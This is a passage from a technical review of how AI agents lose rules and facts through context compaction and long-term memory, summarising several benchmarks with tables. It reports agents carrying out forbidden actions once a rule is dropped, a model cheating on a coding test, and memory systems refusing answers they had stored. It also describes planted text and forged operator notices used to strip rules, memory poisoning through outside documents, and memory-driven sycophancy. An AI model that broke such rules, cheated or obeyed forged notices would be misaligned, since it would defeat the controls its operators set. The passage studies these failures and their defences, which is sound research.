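Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, CONPACT, around "side constraints", which leave the task unchanged but limit how the system may carry it out. They wrote 15 constraints, such as a ban on including the user's name in a reply, and added one at a time to the user's first message in a long history. The histories came from a tool-using agent, a research agent and ordinary chats. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. Its judgements matched a human annotator's in all 50 sampled cases.

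The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived. Histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Compaction method | Tool-using agent | Research agent | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (token deletion) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
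| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 17% is the average over the whole table, including two methods that had almost no chance of keeping an instruction from the first message. Without those two methods, the average is 23%.

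The range is more informative than either average. GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt kept nearly every constraint in the research histories but very few in the chats. The chat results may exaggerate the problem, because each of the shorter chat histories joined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied, even though the instruction began "For the rest of this session". But compaction also lost most of the constraints that people had written for real work. Wang and colleagues tried six compaction methods on 126 constraints from reports of software problems on GitHub, and none kept more than 28.6%.

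Summaries hardly grow with the history, which explains part of the loss. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, the tool-using agent's 10,000-token histories shrank to 533 tokens on average, and its 100,000-token histories to 631. Retention of constraints reached about 90% at the shorter length. At the longer length, the same method kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the user's last message. Users tend to state their rules at the start, where retention was lowest.

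### When someone asks for the forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures what agents do once a rule is gone. Each scenario states a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that breaks the rule. For example, a company forbids email to outside addresses, and the last request is to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. Each model's percentage below comes from 27 runs (nine tasks, run three times each).

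| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | Rule, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did the forbidden task more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the task look like normal unfinished work. That is possible, but for DeepSeek the difference is only 16 runs versus 10.

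A language model also checked five of the models' summaries for the rule. When the rule was still there, the agent never broke it in 90 runs. When it was missing, the agent broke it in 38% of 315 runs. (These counts include runs in which Chen planted text to make the summariser omit the rule, as an attacker might.)

The effect of compaction depended heavily on the type of rule. Five of the nine rules were company policies that no model could know from training, such as a $100 spending limit, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four covered actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by 6 points. A developer who tests only for obviously harmful actions could easily miss the problem.

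To test whether the summary or the acting model caused the violations, Chen had three models summarise for one another on the company policies. With GLM's summaries, violations stayed between 7% and 13% whichever model acted. When GLM worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. The acting model also mattered, since violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% when Claude acted to 93% when DeepSeek did. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure therefore goes a little too far.

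The summaries also had a tight word limit. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Agents with looser limits should do better than the table suggests.

### Repeated rounds

A long session goes through compaction many times, and most agents fold the old summary into the new one. Let *Lₜ* be the history added since the last round, *Cₜ* the summary after round *t*, and *K* the compaction step as before. Then

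$$C_t=K(C_{t-1}\oplus L_t),$$

where ⊕ joins two texts. A rule that the user states once, at the start, reaches *Cₜ* only if every round keeps it. If each round keeps it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of survival is *pᵗ*.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured this on 20 agent configurations, files in which developers write an agent's standing instructions. With Claude Code's compaction prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of the safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. The first round removed the largest share, since later rounds kept on average about two-thirds of the remaining rules. Perhaps the rules that survive the first summary are the ones most likely to be treated as important in later summaries. An agent that reloads its configuration from disk after every compaction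 would avoid this loss, but it would still lose rules that exist only in the conversation.

The harm to behaviour also builds up. In Chen's scenarios, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) describes an agent that never summarises a summary. It writes *Cₜ* from *Lₜ* alone, so each stretch of history is compacted only once, and *C*₁ is lost when *C*₂ replaces it. The paper argues that *C*₁ still has an influence, because the agent had it in context while doing the work in *L*₂. This may be enough to preserve the state of a program, which shows in the agent's later work. It seems less reliable for preserving a prohibition, because an agent that obeys a prohibition may leave no sign of it in the history.

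### Missing rules and ignored rules

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which models became less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grew longer, but kept following requirements to do something. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread more thinly over a long context, an explanation that does not involve compaction. A requirement such as "end every reply with a summary" may last longer because each reply that complies with it serves as a reminder.

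One of the CONPACT experiments helps separate the two causes. It used six constraints that a program or judge could check from the agent's actions, and let gpt-oss-120b reply freely or call tools. The percentages exclude replies too unclear to judge.

| What the model received | Obeyed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
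| Compacted history | 31.8% |
| Compacted history, constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

The model disobeyed the constraint about a quarter of the time even when the full history included it. Compaction lowered obedience by another 42 percentage points, almost to the level of a model that had never received the constraint. The last row shows that the model could follow these constraints when one appeared just before the request. In this test, then, a long context reduced obedience, and the summary reduced it further by deleting the constraint.

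In shorter histories, leaving a rule out of the summary can account for the whole increase in violations. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a full history of 5,900 tokens that included the rule, the model never broke it. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

### Why test scores barely move

If compaction loses this much, agents that compact often should do worse at their work. Salle and colleagues tested this by forcing the coding agent OpenCode to compact at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run, and at the highest about twice. Yet neither its scores nor those of Claude Opus 4.6 changed measurably on tests that involved reproducing research papers and rebuilding software. (On a third test, training small models,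 the results varied too much to tell.)

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, was an exception. Its score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above to 0.38 at 160,000. Each test had only a few tasks, each run twice, so the other models may also have had losses too small to detect.

The same summaries also omitted some of the software test's three rules, which forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. OpenCode's prompt includes a request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The average for all models reached 2.65 by the thirtieth summary, but part of this rise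 is probably because the GPT models compacted more often and so make up more of the later rounds.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had set 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in CONPACT. But it dropped 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of requirements for the product itself. A second judge, from another company, put the overall loss at 24.5% rather than 19%, but found the same contrast between types of constraint.

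Both sets of findings can be true because a benchmark score mostly measures whether the agent finished the job. A summariser is most likely to keep the goal, and the agent can reopen the files that contain its progress. But a rule about how to work often exists only in the conversation. An agent that forgets the ban on internet access can still write a program that passes every test.

A missing rule also does no harm until the agent has a reason to break it. Chen's last request always calls for the forbidden action, but ordinary work rarely does. In the software test, agents broke 23 of 3,940 rules that the latest summary had dropped (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 that it had kept (0.3%), counting each rule once per summary. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both cases, but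 either difference could be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that the missing rules caused violations. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of its cheating before its first compaction.

### How much a summary can hold

Tirmazi and colleagues ask how small a summary can be if it must still answer later questions. They treat compaction as a known problem in computer science. One person, Alice, has the whole history and may send Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question that Alice couldn't see and has to answer it from her message. If *f*(*x*,*y*) is the correct answer to question *y* about history *x*, the smallest summary that keeps the error rate at or below ε has size

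$$B_{\min}(\varepsilon)=R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}(f),$$

where the right-hand side is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob do as well. Decades of results about such messages therefore apply to compaction. By one classic bound, if Bob may ask about any of *n* unrelated yes-or-no facts, Alice must send at least (1 − *H*(ε))*n* bits, where *H*(ε) is the uncertainty of an event with probability ε. For 1,000 facts and an error rate of 10%, that is 531 bits, however good the summariser.

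The paper also compares selecting parts of the history with writing a new summary. For some sets of questions, selection needs more space than writing new text, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *n*. This theoretical saving doesn't make written summaries more reliable in practice.

Tirmazi and colleagues compared a real system with the optimum by giving Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and telling it that all later questions would ask whether an item was on the list. Answers from its summary were only slightly better than guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size had a much lower error rate. A Bloom filter is a row of bits in which each item switches on a few positions, and a program looks up an item by checking whether its positions are on. A language model can't easily write or read such a code, so the filter shows how far the service is from the optimum but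 isn't a practical replacement.

A user's rules are an easier case than 15,000 items, because they are few and predictably important. The rules in Chen's scenarios took up about 47 tokens, which fits in a summary of several hundred tokens, so lack of space alone can't explain why summarisers drop them.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

A better prompt helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3.

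In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the program keeps rules in a separate store and adds them back word for word after every compaction, so their survival doesn't depend on the summariser. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. In a separate test, agents completed 99% of the permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning didn't make them refuse more. Pinning failed in up to 17% of runs when a forged operator notice cancelled the rule, because a model can't reliably tell a genuine notice from a false one when both arrive as text.

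Pinning works only if the program can identify the constraints. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any lasting constraints to a list, which the program attaches to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history, and obedience on a two-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. They describe adding constraints and skipping duplicates, but not removing a constraint that the user later withdraws.

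The extractor also leaves out background facts that don't state a rule, such as "I'm a contractor", and without that fact the chatbot gives the wrong answer. Zerhoudi and colleagues' system handles such facts better, at least in principle, because its classifier checks whether removing a line could make some action unsafe. It can therefore protect "the patient is allergic to penicillin" although the sentence contains no command. The system copies constraints and step-by-step procedures exactly, compresses the rest, and checks that every constraint it identified is still there. It kept 96% of safety rules over five rounds. If the protected lines don't fit within the limit, it reports this instead of dropping some of them.

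Slipstream checks the summary against what the agent does next. Normally the agent waits for its summary and then works from it, so an error in the summary also affects the later steps that might have revealed it. Slipstream lets the agent continue with the full history while another process writes the summary. A language model then judges whether the summary supports the same plan as the steps the agent has just taken and contains the facts those steps relied on. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts to use it.

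In one of the paper's examples, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent with the full history was about to leave the second file alone and start testing, so a comparison would expose the mistake.

Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream with two open models on software and web research tasks. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and runs took 11% to 40% less time because the agent no longer had to wait. In one setup only, they also tried letting the agent continue without checking the summary. This saved time but hardly changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain in that setup came from the check.

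The judge is given only a few steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in software work. Most of the errors that Chen and colleagues could observe appeared within that many steps. But the inbox agent could use those steps to list more emails, which the summary would support, and the judge might then have no sign that the summary had left out the ban on deleting emails.

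## Choosing what to remember and recall

A fact that survives every round of compaction is still lost when the conversation ends, unless the system saves it. Suppose the contractor mentions their status in March and asks about parental leave in June. The chatbot can use the earlier remark only if a program saved it in March, kept it correct until June and then recalled it.

Long-term memory involves four choices, and neither the user nor the generator can see much of any of them.

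| Choice | What the system decides | What the user can see | What the generator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Which facts from a conversation to save | The saved entries, if the product lists them | Nothing about facts the system did not save |
| Updating | Whether a new fact joins, changes or replaces an old entry | The current version, if the product lists it | The current version, if the system recalls it |
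| Recall | Which entries to add to the context for this question | Usually only the answer | The chosen entries, but not the others |
| Forgetting | Which entries to delete or rank lower | A missing entry, if they remember that it was there | Nothing |

Some products skip the choice of what to recall. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually seem to put a fixed set of entries into the context at the start of each conversation. This avoids mistakes in recall, but the generator then has to ignore irrelevant entries, and a system with thousands of entries still has to select which ones to include.

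### A score for recall

The best-known recall score comes from a simulated village. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, had a language model play the villagers, and a program kept a log of what each one had seen and done. To decide which log entries the model should see, the program scored them all:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency}+\alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance}+\alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}.$$

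Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program saves the entry. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program rescales each score across the entries, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, then adds the three with all weights set to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

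Suppose an assistant that uses this score has three entries and room for two, and the user asks, "What should I cook tonight?" The system saved the allergy 30 days ago and hasn't recalled it since. The importance ratings and similarities are invented.

| Entry | Hours since last use | Recency | Importance | Similarity | After rescaling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Made pasta last night" | 20 | 0.905 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 + 0 + 1 | 1.92 |
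| "Bought a frying pan" | 3 | 0.985 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 + 0 + 0.67 | 1.67 |
| "Allergic to peanuts" | 720 | 0.027 | 8 | 0.30 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1.00 |

The generator receives the memories about the pasta and the frying pan but not the one about the allergy, so it may suggest noodles in peanut sauce. Rating the allergy 10 for importance would not have helped, because it already has the highest rescaled importance. Doubling the weight on importance would put the allergy first, but only narrowly, with a score of 2.00 to 1.92.

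Recalling an entry also raises its recency score, which makes the program more likely to select it again, while the scores of entries it passes over keep falling. If the system had recalled the allergy an hour earlier, the entry would have scored 2.00 and come first. Losing old entries this way does little harm in a simulated village, where a character can safely forget an old breakfast, but a real user still has the allergy a month after mentioning it.

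Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents, uses a similar idea. According to *ThinkFlow* (2026), Mem0's system extracts the essential facts from a conversation, then decides whether to insert, modify, remove or disregard each one. Mem0's *Memory Decay for Long Running Agents* describes an optional recall setting that multiplies an entry's relevance score by a decay factor. Mem0 argues that repeated retrieval is a better sign of usefulness than age, and recommends the setting for coding agents, personal assistants and support bots. This suits a project's current file names, which come up constantly. But a rarely needed fact, such as an allergy, gets no boost from repeated retrieval, and a low decay factor reduces its score even when it is highly relevant. Mem0 also notes that decay does not resolve contradictions between entries.

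Poor recall is hard to notice because almost any entry about the user looks plausible. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a paper about another memory product, warns that the component that learns what to recall can stop having any effect for months without anyone noticing.

### Letting the model manage its own memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the language model choose what to remember and recall. Its design borrows from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The context holds fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The model can search everything else by calling functions.

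When the context is about 70% full, the program warns the model, which can then copy important facts into its notes or long-term storage. When the context is full, the program compacts a batch of messages, for example half the context window, but keeps the originals indefinitely in a database that the model can search.

Packer and colleagues asked models questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when it could search the originals through MemGPT. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 66.9%. This is good evidence for keeping the original messages. However, every question explicitly referred to an earlier conversation, which gave the model a reason to search that a question like "What should I cook tonight?" would not.

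A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), calls this problem "memory blindness": the model has no indication that a critical fact is in storage. As at the other decision points, a bad choice raises no error. The user doesn't see it either, because the model edits its notes without the user's approval.

### Errors in writing and updating

A memory system can only recall entries it has stored. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how well commercial and open-source memory systems create and maintain these entries. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, whose jobs, health and tastes changed over time. The conversations contain 14,948 "memory points", single facts worth saving, and come with 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the sampled material correct.

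The benchmark has a separate gold standard for each of three operations:

- For extraction, it lists the facts that the system should save from each session.
- For updating, it lists pairs of old and new entries, such as a job title before and after a promotion.
- For question answering, it gives a reference answer to each question.

In the shorter version, each user's history averages about 160,000 tokens. The longer version keeps the same facts and questions but adds unrelated material, such as general-knowledge questions and mathematics, to reach about a million tokens. For most systems, GPT-4o wrote the answers from up to 20 recalled entries. It also judged the results. All figures below are percentages.

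| System | Facts saved | Entries accurate | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shorter histories** | | | | | | | |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
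| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| **Longer histories** | | | | | | | |
| MemOS | 81.9 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 34.5 | 64.4 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| Supermemory | 53.0 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 82.4 | 53.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Zep | – | – | 37.4 | 62.1 | 50.2 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| Memobase | 6.2 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 95.4 | 33.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 2.2 | 41.3 | 1.5 | 98.4 | 32.4 | 21.8 | 45.7 |
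| Mem0 | 3.2 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 54.6 |

(Zep has no function for listing everything it saved from a session, so Chen and colleagues couldn't score its extraction.)

Most failed updates were omissions. No system made a wrong update in more than 1.2% of cases, but all except MemOS missed more than half of the updates they should have made. Chen and colleagues trace the omissions mainly to extraction, because a system that never saved the old fact has nothing to update. They caution that the low rate of wrong updates isn't reassuring, since so few facts reached the updating step.

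An early error in a memory entry then affects every later answer that depends on it. In one example, a user, Barbara, mentions a promotion to Senior Researcher, but when asked for her current title, the memory system replies "Lead Research Scientist". The system may never have saved the promotion, may have failed to replace the old title, or may have had the right entry available and still answered badly. A test that scores only the answer can't distinguish these cases.

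The accuracy of the final answers is a weak guide to how well a system updates its entries. In the shorter histories, Zep got almost twice as many updates right as Mem0, but its answer accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points higher. One reason may be that only 180 of the 3,467 questions specifically test changes over time. Another 828 ask about things the user never mentioned, so the right response is to admit not knowing. A system with an almost empty memory can do well on those, which may be how Mem0 answered 28.1% of the questions correctly in the longer histories after saving 3.2% of the facts.

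MemOS ranks first on most measures, but several of the benchmark's authors also developed MemOS. It also saved far more than the others. In the shorter histories it stored 71,793 entries, nearly five for every fact on the list, and about 40% of them were inaccurate or irrelevant. HaluMem does not score recall separately, because Chen and colleagues consider it less prone to invention than the other steps. If a system stores a correct entry but still answers wrongly, the error could therefore come from recall or from the generator. A recall failure can also look like a missed update, because the updating test examines only the ten entries most relevant to each change.

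### Entries that have gone stale

A memory entry that is correct when the system saves it can be false a year later, and users rarely mention the change. For example, someone whose entry reads "permanent employee" might ask how to invoice the company for March. This implies that they are now a contractor, but doesn't explicitly contradict the entry.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such cases. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. They tested each case with three kinds of request:

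- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day"
- an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commuting plan for the week

The best model answered 55.2% of the 1,200 requests correctly. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in a request, even though those with a large enough context window received the whole conversation history, including both statements. Better recall alone would not fix this, because the model also has to work out that one fact cancels the other.

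Explicit contradictions are easier. The MemoryAgentBench benchmark includes long lists of facts in which later statements overwrite earlier ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program that always takes the newest statement, and it answered 80.25% of the questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, the benchmark's reference answer is inconsistent with the newest statements. One list replaces "The capital of India is New Delhi" with "The capital of India is Grosseto", but the reference answer is still New Delhi. Two language models were marked correct on about 83% to 85% of the questions that the program could solve but only 10% to 12% of those 67, so some of their apparent failures to update were correct updates.

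A system may also decline to answer when a user's question contradicts a saved fact. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that three memory systems used a saved fact to correct the user's false premise in only 14.6%, 20.1% and 35.1% of cases. They invented an answer in less than 5%, and most of the remaining failures were refusals, although the relevant entry was available. The systems in HaluMem did comparatively well on such questions. The outcome may therefore depend on how a system presents its entries to the generator, as *MemTrace* also found.

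### Mistakes stored as experience

Some agents save records of their own work and use them as examples for similar tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and then saved its own runs under different rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

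| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they saved every run than when they saved none, and the difference was clear for two of them. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following, an agent's tendency to produce a similar output when a new task closely resembles a saved one, whether or not the saved output was right. Saving the new run as well spreads the error further. To test this with the driving agent, they retrieved the same examples but replaced each saved path with the correct one. Performance improved at once, and the gap kept growing where the agent had been saving every run, which is strong evidence that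 the stored errors caused the harm.

The best results came from a filter that knew the correct answers, which few live systems have. Using a language model as the filter helped a great deal with health records, but the driving agent still did worse than with no new runs. Whether deletion helped also depended on the filter. Removing records that had led to poor results raised the success rate with network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% under the strict filter, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results.

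Agents can also save general lessons drawn from their runs. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue that errors in lessons are harder to remove, because a bad lesson shapes the agent's next runs, and new lessons drawn from those runs can repeat the error even after someone has deleted the original. They tested three models on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, the average success rate was 40.6% for a basic agent without memory, 53.5% with raw runs saved, 49.0% with lessons saved and 49.3% with both.

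The paper's method saved only the raw runs, wrote fresh guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. It succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, but it also learns from past results which kind of guidance to write, so discarding the guidance may explain only part of the gain. The evidence that errors return through new lessons is correlational. However, raw runs did better than saved lessons in seven of the nine combinations, and that result doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right.

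### False entries from outside

An attacker can try to mislead an assistant by getting a false entry into its memory. This requires either direct access to the memory store or a way to put text where the assistant will read it, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. If the system saves the text as a fact, the entry persists after the session ends and can affect answers unrelated to the original document.

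HaluMem gives some idea of how easily memory systems save unconfirmed claims. In its conversations, the assistant sometimes mentions something false about the user, and the user neither confirms nor denies it. In the shorter histories, the five systems that Chen and colleagues could score saved between 19% and 55% of these claims. MemOS saved the most, and its share rose to 71% in the longer histories. Systems that save more facts also tend to save more false ones. No attacker was involved in these tests, so deliberate attempts could succeed more or less often.

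A system can protect its memory by recording the source of each entry, treating claims in outside documents as claims, not as facts about the user, and asking the user before it saves anything that would change later actions. If someone discovers a hostile document, they can also use the recorded sources to find and delete everything that came from it. These defences are weaker if the false text appears to come from the user.

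### Memories that don't belong in the answer

A correct and current entry can still make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two such problems. In "cross-domain leakage", a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another, such as education details appearing in medical advice. In "memory-induced sycophancy", the model shifts a factual answer towards beliefs the user has expressed before. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy.

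Pulipaka and colleagues measured these rates on combinations of memories and questions chosen to make models fail. They searched for the combinations automatically, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. The results show that nearly every model has the problem when tested this way, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

The benchmark also includes 100 questions for which the model should use its memories, so a model that ignores all its memories can't score well overall. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on leakage and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the questions that needed memory.

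Models are worse than people at ignoring irrelevant memories. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored a single irrelevant preference in 86% of cases, while models did so in 6% to 38%. When models had to choose how to treat a preference, more capable base models did worse. The paper suggests that these models pay closer attention to everything in their context.

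Recall systems make this harder by returning something even when nothing fits. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved entries even for questions where none were relevant, and that these entries made the answers more agreeable in tone. One prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a warning to the generator that "Most retrieved episodes will be off-topic" and that a generic answer is better than a forced connection. This leaves the generator, rather than the recall stage, to choose which entries to use, and the other results suggest it is not good at this.

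A stricter filter can also remove relevant memories. A rule that kept medical memories out of cooking questions would prevent some leakage, but it would also exclude the peanut allergy, the one entry that matters for the question about dinner.

### Testing the choices themselves

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to find out which choice failed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) runs the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent writes and recalls its own memories. In the second, a perfect retriever searches the entries that the agent wrote. In the third, the model receives the correct facts directly. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the accuracies, then

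$$\text{recall loss}\approx A_2-A_1,\qquad \text{writing loss}\approx A_3-A_2,\qquad \text{use loss}\approx 1-A_3.$$

For the dinner question, the assistant would fail the first condition and probably pass the second, which suggests the problem is in recall. The paper says these differences indicate the likely stage but don't give an exact breakdown, because the stages can interact.

*MemDerive* (2026) investigates wrong answers without access to the system's internals, by asking follow-up questions about the facts the correct answer depends on. It has 2,818 of these probes for 1,029 questions. If an assistant suggests peanut noodles to a user with a peanut allergy but answers "Do I have any allergies?" correctly, it has the fact but failed to gather it when making the suggestion. If it can't answer that question either, the fact is unavailable, and a better recall score might not help.

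*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) covers conflicts that the saved evidence doesn't settle. It tests whether a model notices the conflict and reasons about its cause. One track gives the model a prepared set of memories, so the results don't depend on how well a memory system extracted them.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to store a source and a date with each entry. Dates are enough to resolve most explicit contradictions, as the simple program of Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed, and a source lets a developer check an entry against the original words. The system in *D²ACCI* (2026) links each fact to the message it came from, and its logs also list the entries that it filtered out or dropped, which most of the designs above don't show. Dates also let a system keep old entries without treating them as current. *PACMI* (2026) scores a former job as a valid answer to a question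 about the past but as an error when the question is about the present. But dates alone can't reveal implicit contradictions, such as a request about invoices that makes the entry "permanent employee" out of date.

Users can correct some errors if the product shows them its memory entries. They would immediately spot a wrong job title, for example, but a missing fact is much harder to notice, and most update failures in HaluMem were omissions. None of the experiments described here let users edit the entries, so it is unknown how many errors they would catch.

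Keeping the raw record protects against bad extraction, because the system can go back to what the user said. The results for MemGPT and for saved runs both support keeping it. But doing so takes more storage, retains personal details that a user may want deleted, and doesn't correct mistakes in the record itself, as the driving agent's saved runs showed. Someone or something also has to decide to search the record.

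When neither dates nor sources resolve a conflict between entries, the system can decline to choose. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system that compares each new entry with existing ones and, if they contradict each other, asks the agent whether to replace the old one, keep it, or save both with a flag for human review. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), several sources disagree about the user, and the system has to learn which to trust and when to abstain. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but the systems in *MemTrace* refused to give users answers that they had in storage. If a leave policy depends on employment status, the chatbot could ask, "Are you still a permanent employee?"

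## Scoring each stage against known evidence

HaluMem could score saving and updating separately because its designers knew which facts each system should have stored. A developer can test the rest of a pipeline the same way. For each test question, someone writes the correct answer and marks the chunks or sentences that support it. A program then checks the output of every stage for that evidence.

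### How much evidence reaches the generator

Let *E* be the evidence marked for a question and *Xⱼ* the text that stage *j* passes on. Evidence survival after that stage is

$$\text{survival}_j=\frac{|E\cap X_j|}{|E|}.$$

For the contractor's question, *E* contains the main rule and the exception. If the retriever finds both, survival is 1. If the cut-off then removes the exception, survival falls to 1/2.

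Over a whole test set, survival is also the probability that a randomly chosen piece of evidence is still present. Call this event *Aⱼ*. In a pipeline that runs once, a stage can only pass on evidence that it received, so a piece that reaches the generator must have survived every earlier stage. *Aₙ* therefore implies *Aₙ₋₁*, and the definition of conditional probability gives *P*(*Aₙ*) = *P*(*Aₙ* | *Aₙ₋₁*) · *P*(*Aₙ₋₁*). Repeating the step back to the first stage gives

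$$P(A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\,P(A_3\mid A_2)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_{n-1}).$$

The rates in this example are invented.

| Stage | Share of incoming evidence kept | Pieces left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Search (rewriter and retriever) | 0.90 | 900 |
| Reranker and cut-off | 0.90 | 810 |
| Compressor | 0.90 | 729 |
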